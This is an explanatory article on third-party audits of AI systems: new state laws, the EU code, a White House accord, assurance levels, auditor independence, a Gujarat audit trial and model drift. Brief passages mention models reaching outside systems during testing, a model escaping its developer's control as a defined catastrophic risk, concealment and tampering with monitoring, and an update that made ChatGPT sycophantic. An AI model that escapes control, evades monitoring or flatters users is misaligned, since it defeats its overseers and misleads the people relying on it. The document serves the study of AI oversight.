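# Quarterly third-party audits of AI systems and the scores they use

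## What a third-party AI audit is and who requires one

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination by an organization that neither built nor bought the system. The auditor tests the system, or reviews how its developer works, against stated criteria and reports how far the system or developer meets them. Some audits happen once, while others repeat every year or every three or four months. Many express the result as a number, which may be a rate, a score that combines several rates, or a mark that the system has to reach.

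Third-party AI audits are new, at least for the companies that build the most capable models. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of these companies. Its law requires one audit a year, beginning in 2028. Quarterly testing exists mainly in the voluntary certification of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) under standards such as AIUC-1.

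### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Writers use several terms for outside scrutiny of AI, often loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related versions of one activity. But they produce different things, as the example of a restaurant kitchen shows.

An evaluation is a measurement, such as recording that a kitchen's fridge is at four degrees. Verification checks a particular claim, such as checking the temperature log to see whether the fridge never goes above five degrees, as the owner states. An audit is broader. An inspector checks the kitchen against the hygiene rules by taking some measurements, reading some records, and questioning the cook, then reports where the kitchen meets the rules and where it falls short. Certification is a decision that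 may follow the audit, in which the body behind the rules issues a dated certificate that it can later withdraw.

The terms first-party, second-party and third-party describe who conducts an audit. In a first-party audit, an organization checks its own work. In a second-party audit, the check is done by a customer, who has a stake in the result, or by someone the customer sends. A third-party auditor works for neither the organization nor the customer. The audited organization can still pay the auditor. This is common, and the new state laws on AI audits allow it as long as the fee does not depend on the findings.

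*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that sign off on corporate accounts. Those firms stake their reputation on the signature, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. The comparison is fair for the auditors' incentives but works less well for the standards they apply. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, whereas the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that people who test AI systems still find it hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure.

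### What the auditor examines

An AI auditor may look at a finished product, the model underneath it, or the way a developer manages risk. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. The invented example below, which later sections also use, shows the difference.

Larkfield is an online furniture shop with a customer-service agent on its website. The agent answers questions about orders, looks up accounts and issues refunds of up to $200. A software vendor built the agent on a general-purpose language model, which the vendor rents from a large AI company.

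An auditor of the product poses as customers, some of them dishonest, in messages to the agent and records whether it pays out refunds it should refuse or reveals someone else's address. The result depends on Larkfield's written instructions, the limits in the refund tool and any filters the vendor added. It applies to this agent as currently set up and may no longer hold if the instructions change.

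An auditor of the model questions it directly, without Larkfield's additions. The questions are likely to cover more serious risks, such as whether the model gives useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The answers matter to many more people because thousands of other products may run on the same model, but this audit doesn't cover refunds.

An auditor of a developer's safety practices reads the company's safety policy, interviews staff, and checks records to see whether the company ran the tests it had promised to run before a release and whether anyone had the authority to stop that release. The auditor might never send the model a message. Most of the audit duties that legislators wrote in 2026 require this kind of audit, though headlines may call them "audits of frontier models".

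### Indicators, composite scores and pass marks

Suppose an auditor holds 500 test conversations with the Larkfield agent for each of three faults. The agent discloses another customer's details in 2 conversations (0.4%), grants a refund against the shop's policy in 15 (3%), and misstates the return terms in 40 (8%). Each failure rate is an indicator, a measurement used to calculate a score. The auditor can combine the three indicators into a single number, called a composite score, by subtracting each rate from 100 so that higher is better, then averaging the results (99.6, 97 and 92) to get 96.2. The agent passes if the pass mark, the minimum score required, is 95, but fails if it is 97.

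The auditor can't tell from the conversations alone which mark to use or whether averaging makes sense. Two leaks of private data may well matter more than forty muddled answers about returns. Somebody has to decide how much each kind of failure matters, preferably before seeing the results.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to a small group of companies called "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Larkfield and its vendor are both far below these thresholds.

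The act covers "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

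Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it handles such risks. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies above those thresholds, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its own models internally.

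The developer must hire an independent third party once a year to audit its compliance. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may set conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read them on its premises and not copy them. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, assesses the internal controls in detail, and sets out its own method and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

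Lawyers' summaries differ on what the audit covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations generally. The audit clause is narrower and refers to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in another section. The audit would still partly cover incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

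The dates need similar care. Cooley, a law firm, answers the question of when the law goes into effect with 1 January 2028, while Wilson Sonsini, another firm, describes two waves. The statute bears out the two waves:

- The act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day a large frontier developer needs a disclosure statement on file with the state.
- The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028.
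- The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly required the developer to retain an auditor every year but set no deadline for the auditor to finish. The time allowed for publication starts only when the developer receives the report, so the public may have to wait until well into 2028, or longer, to read the first one.

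Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

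A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A poor report carries no penalty in itself, but a developer that violates its own framework does face one, and an auditor who documents the violation gives the state much of the evidence it needs. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

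The act does require one quarterly report, although developers may choose another reasonable schedule. In it, a large frontier developer summarizes for the state any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer writes the report itself, with no auditor involved. According to Wilson Sonsini, the California and New York laws on frontier developers contain the same duty. Neither of those laws requires an independent audit.

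### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not specify who must be audited. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", a body the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish criteria on technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

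The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. It also says that companies do not need such an audit to develop or run an AI system. They may still have a reason to get one, because when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the recognised standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

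The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. The registry is due by 1 January 2029, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with an auditee while taking part in its audit. The public can report misconduct through the registry's website. Licensed accountants are conditionally exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to their own board.

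Illinois developers may need an auditor from the day California's criteria for recognising good auditors are due, a year before California's registry has to open. The first Illinois auditors will probably have to show their competence without the criteria or the registry. The Illinois act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not name any. The Transparency Coalition counts only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023.

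Virginia has gone less far. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and predicted more activity in legislatures, saying "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, California has rules for AI auditing, but its frontier law does not require anyone to buy an audit.

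### The European code of practice

European law already requires some reviews similar to AI audits. Cooley mentions the conformity assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems, and the independent audits of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

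The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the same class that Illinois calls frontier models. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test such a model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model and update it when something important changes. They update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

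This arrangement combines an external evaluation with a duty to update. An outside evaluator tests the model. Unlike in Illinois, no auditor reviews the company's records to certify that it followed its own procedures, although the AI Office has the power to make its own inquiries.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a pledge. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document with "super intelligence" as the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

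1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
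4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and oversees the repairs.

Banks and insurers have long organised their risk management in much the same way. The reference to break-ins arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each recently disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord. The White House's later list names SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves".

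In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, each company committed to forming its internal team, hiring an external auditor and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same day. Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards against which an auditor would normally check the controls. This could be useful if the auditor helps draft the standards, but the auditor would then be less independent when applying them.

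### Who decides what is good enough

None of these measures sets a numerical score or a pass mark for safety. They differ in what the outsider looks at and in who writes the criteria.

| Measure | What the outsider looks at | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the section on frameworks and reports | The state lists the topics; the developer sets its own risk thresholds |
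| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company opts for an audit | The state sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own metrics |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | Open until the study reports |
| EU code of practice | The model's systemic risks | The provider, in a framework that the AI Office can question |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company, with common standards still to come |

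In the Illinois act, the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million determine who is covered, and those of 50 casualties and $1 billion determine which harms count. The auditor gives a verbal finding rather than a score, stating whether the company "substantially complied". Much of that finding depends on whether the company followed a document it wrote itself.

A developer with lax thresholds can therefore earn a clean report by following them to the letter, while a stricter competitor that slips once has to publish a deviation. A reader who ranked the two by their audits would get the order wrong. The act offers some protection. The framework must address all ten topics and is public, so critics can attack a weak one, and false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are violations. Legislators also had a reason to avoid setting a numerical pass mark. Evaluation methods are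 so unsettled that one written into a statute in 2026 might have measured the wrong thing for years.

Fixed numerical targets are easier to agree on when the question is narrow. For example, in the court-supervised reviews of how Meta delivers housing advertisements, the reviewer checks a measured gap between groups of users against a target that both sides accepted in advance.

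## Choosing the auditor, the scope and the access

Before testing starts, somebody has to decide who will choose and pay the auditor, what the auditor will examine, and what material the auditor may see. These decisions limit what the final report can support, however good the tests are. A narrow question, for example, makes an audit easier to score, but readers are more likely to read too much into the result.

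### What the audit covers and what it leaves out

Suppose the vendor of Larkfield's customer-service agent orders an audit. The contract covers only the agent on the website, in English, with its settings of 1 March, and tests for the three faults from the earlier example: leaked personal details, wrongful refunds and wrong return terms. The agent passes, and Larkfield puts an "independently audited AI" badge on its home page. Customers who see the badge will probably assume it covers all the AI in the shop.

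Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. Someone examines one part, correctly, and then treats the finding as a description of the whole. They are writing about the companies that build the most capable models, but the four forms they describe could all occur at Larkfield:

- The auditor tests the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Larkfield's staff use a second agent that can refund up to $5,000, and nobody audited it.
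- The system changes after the test. In April the vendor raises the refund limit or switches to a cheaper model, and the March result no longer describes the agent that customers talk to.
- Safe parts add up to something unsafe. The agent refuses to give out an address, but it confirms a street name in one chat and a house number in the next.
- The auditor checks one boundary while the danger lies behind another. The chat window resists every trick, but the transcripts sit on a poorly protected server.

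At a frontier company, an unguarded server might hold the model's weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. They list four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security failures, and harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents it didn't cover involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately left slow effects on society out of the list, such as people losing skills they hand over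 to machines.

An audit of a whole company costs more, and many readers don't need one. A shop considering the same agent as Larkfield mainly wants to know about that agent. A narrow scope does little harm if the report states it plainly and lists each exclusion with the reason for it, including any refusal of access. Larkfield's report could state the scope in one line: "website agent, English, settings of 1 March; staff agent and data storage not examined". The auditor also needs some freedom to widen the scope, so that a tester who discovers the staff agent in the second week can examine it.

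### What the auditor may see

An auditor with black-box access can only send messages to a system and read the replies. White-box access lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, while gray-box access gives a partial view of the internals. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

Larkfield's auditor can see the agent write "your refund is approved" in the chat window, but needs the payment log to check whether any money moved. The agent's written instructions may contain a rule that nobody thought to test, such as being lenient with customers who threaten a bad review. An employee may mention in an interview that the team switches off the refund limit before holidays, a practice that isn't documented anywhere.

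Auditors of frontier models also need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, to learn what it could do if those safeguards failed. They need evidence that the model they tested is the one the public uses. For the most demanding audits, they also need an account of how the company used its computing power, because any unexplained portion could have gone into a model the auditor doesn't know about.

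Companies object that giving auditors this access could expose trade secrets and help thieves. Businesses negotiating a merger solve the same problem by letting a small team read the sensitive files under controlled conditions, and keeping that team separate from the people who could exploit them. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's software, which hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that were not in production. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as auditors do in other fields.

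### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and method into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusions.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a system; an overview of its safeguards; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
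| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
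| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by separate teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it collected itself, which is enough to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but not a determined fraud. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

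The proposal sets AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several co-authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and such organizations could gain from a larger market for audits. A second estimate from someone who neither sells nor buys audits would be useful.

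An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, not how well the company did. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a company advertises that it was "audited at AAL-3", its customers still need to ask what the auditor found.

### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor with good access can find faults but may have reasons not to report them. An auditee that selects its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If it also pays the auditor and can dismiss it, the auditor risks losing current and future work by reporting faults. The auditee doesn't have to hold all these powers alone. Meta and the US Justice Department, for instance, jointly chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to review Meta's housing advertisements.

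The usual minimum rule is that an auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but too weak, because an auditor on a flat fee may still hope for more work or continued access. They would add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, public disclosure of financial ties, and a limit on the share of an auditor's income from any one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent. A specialist firm might be unable to stay below it because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

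How much difference payment and selection make is an empirical question, and the best evidence on it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules require audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years. No firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

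Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to find out whether the reports were true and whether a different arrangement would improve them. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 of these to a new arrangement for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

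1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central fund. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
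4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-check readings at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors there didn't know that anyone might check them. They had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Many auditors were evidently making up numbers that looked safe. The prices also suggest this, since these plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

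Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants themselves falsely reported 29% of readings (each plant has several) as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so it is unlikely that the new arrangement simply attracted more honest firms.

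About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

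The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the assigned group just as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. But every assigned auditor started receiving them at the same time, so this comparison isn't randomized.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor hired by Larkfield's vendor has the same reasons to be lenient as one hired by a textile factory. The same firms in Gujarat behaved differently under different terms, so changing the terms is probably better protection than choosing a reputable auditor. The buyer should also check the price. If an auditor offers for $50,000 the kind of work that Brundage and colleagues put at $300,000 or more, the buyer should ask which parts the auditor will actually do.

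Back-checks would suit AI agents well. A second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the test conversations on the same version of the agent and compare the results. Once enough firms can run the same tests, the body that issues the certificates could also assign the auditors.

The trial is a weaker guide for frontier developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, along with legal limits and standard measurement methods for pollutants. Frontier AI has no comparable agreed limits, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation. With so few evaluators, random assignment could send a specialist in deceptive models to judge a biological risk. Back-checking an interview or a confidential file is also harder than taking a second water sample, because the second auditor needs the same access as the first.

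In the year before the study, the regulator in Gujarat cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so an honest bad report could cost a plant a lot of money. The Illinois act does not penalize a company for a bad report in itself, so more truthful audits may change the behavior of AI companies less than they changed that of factories. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

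### Should the auditee pay?

Having AI companies pay for their own audits has two advantages. The companies that create a risk pay for examining it, and audits can start without a new public budget. Companies have long paid testing firms such as Underwriters Laboratories in this way, and defenders of these firms can argue that a lenient laboratory would soon ruin its reputation.

Whether that argument works depends on who reads the report. A manufacturer that wants to reassure customers needs a laboratory they trust. A plant that has to file a report with a regulator only needs the report to be favorable, and in Gujarat a reputation for leniency brought auditors business. Having the company pay the auditor is therefore easier to defend for a voluntary certificate that buyers examine closely than for an audit required by law. Illinois law requires its audits, though publication may bring them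 some critical readers.

Insurers, large customers, or a fund managed by a regulator or industry body could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues see particular merit in insurers and regulators, since insurers lose money when an audit misses a risk. That incentive weakens for disasters larger than the insurer has agreed to cover, which are the ones the frontier laws are about. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single payment model because they see too little evidence to choose one. A modest starting point, based on the Gujarat arrangement, would be for companies to pay into a common fund and for somebody else to pick the auditor.

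### METR at Anthropic

An auditor can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company for access and for permission to publish. One example is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it accepts no compensation for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

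In 2026 METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and required roughly two and a half full-time evaluators. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The assessment was close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered a single question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

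METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement, based on a combined index of test scores, was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

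Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

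Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals could use a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just suits the company. They also can't interpret the hidden evidence for themselves, and METR says that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

Deep access still let METR find a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that no outsider could have found. METR read the private version of a report on model risks that Anthropic had published in August, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".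 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An audit limited to whether the risk was low would have missed this possible crossing.

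METR's dependence on access does not seem to have stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic invited METR back three months later and gave it more material to review. This is encouraging, but it is one company's treatment of one evaluator, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look open. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Having several evaluators would make it harder to punish one of them quietly.

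Redaction would matter less if someone outside the company other than the auditor could read the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The Illinois act requires a developer to send the state only the redacted copy. A second auditor with access to the full file could also confirm that the evidence supports the conclusions without revealing that evidence.

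### Accrediting and overseeing auditors

Readers comparing two audit reports will struggle to tell which auditor was careful, especially if both reports have gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". They base the proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. A similar board for AI could set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and decertify bad auditors.

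Certifying auditors does not ensure that they report accurately. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, term limits and the threat of decertification, but they still misreported on a large scale. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. A board for AI would therefore need the money and the legal right to repeat part of an auditor's work, because a public register of approved auditors would not be enough.

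Strict independence rules could also exclude too many of the people who understand the technology. When Brundage and colleagues made their count, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, and many experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no such shares, that everyone else should disclose what they own, and that recent employees of AI companies should work only as specialists on narrow tasks. This keeps the expertise but makes the audits somewhat less independent. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

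Early standards are much less likely to freeze immature methods or turn audits into box-ticking, as some critics fear, if they govern the auditor's conduct and leave the choice of tests open. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organizations founded in December 2025, took this approach in its first standard, AEF-1. The standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on results, and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own measures. Such rules should remain usable when a new model is released. However, the forum's members are writing rules for themselves, which is why Brundage and colleagues want a government to have final approval of the board's standards.

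Governments could instead audit AI systems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, shows that a public body can build the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep such experts, and they worry about giving one institution so much power over AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. California has chosen a version of this. Its agency will have to decide whether to inspect finished audits or only the auditors' qualifications.

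## How often to audit

If Larkfield's vendor changes the agent a month after a yearly audit, customers spend the next eleven months talking to a system that no outsider has examined. More frequent audits shorten this gap, but each one costs money, and an auditor who returns every three months will usually look less deeply on each visit.

### How much systems change between audits

Drift is a change in a system's behavior after somebody has tested it. In an early measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, which a safety auditor might count as an improvement. An audit from March would have made the June version look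 better at identifying primes, and more willing to answer sensitive questions, than it was.

Those two versions were labeled, so a customer could see that something had changed. Other drift happens without a new label. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that from 5 August 2025 it sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to misconfigured servers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were complaining about.

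Some faults come and go within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company started withdrawing the update three days later, and admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-release evaluations had tracked this behavior.

Planned releases are also more frequent than most audits. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, gaps of 97 and 29 days. A vendor that always moved to the newest version would have run its agent on three models in a little over four months. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that old test results now lose their value sooner.

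### Four ways to time an audit

| Timing | What it is good at catching | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Weak procedures, missing records, faults that take deep access to find | Faults that appear and do harm between visits | Weeks of work for auditor and staff, once |
| Every quarter | Changes in behavior, including ones nobody announced | Short-lived faults; anything outside the test set | Moderate if the tests are mostly automated |
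| At each release or major change | Faults that the change introduces, ideally before customers meet them | Changes that nobody reports or thinks important | Hard to budget; can hold up a release |
| Continuous monitoring | Brief faults, and rare ones that only real customers trigger | Faults for which nobody has built an alarm | Permanent staff and stored customer conversations |

Auditors usually visit once a year for certificates that cover a company's procedures, and Illinois chose the same interval for frontier developers. A certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, lasts three years with a surveillance audit each year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Certificates under the EU's AI Act can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, according to the text in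 Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. These periods make sense for a management process, which changes slowly, but they are harder to defend for the behavior of an agent whose underlying model may change several times a year.

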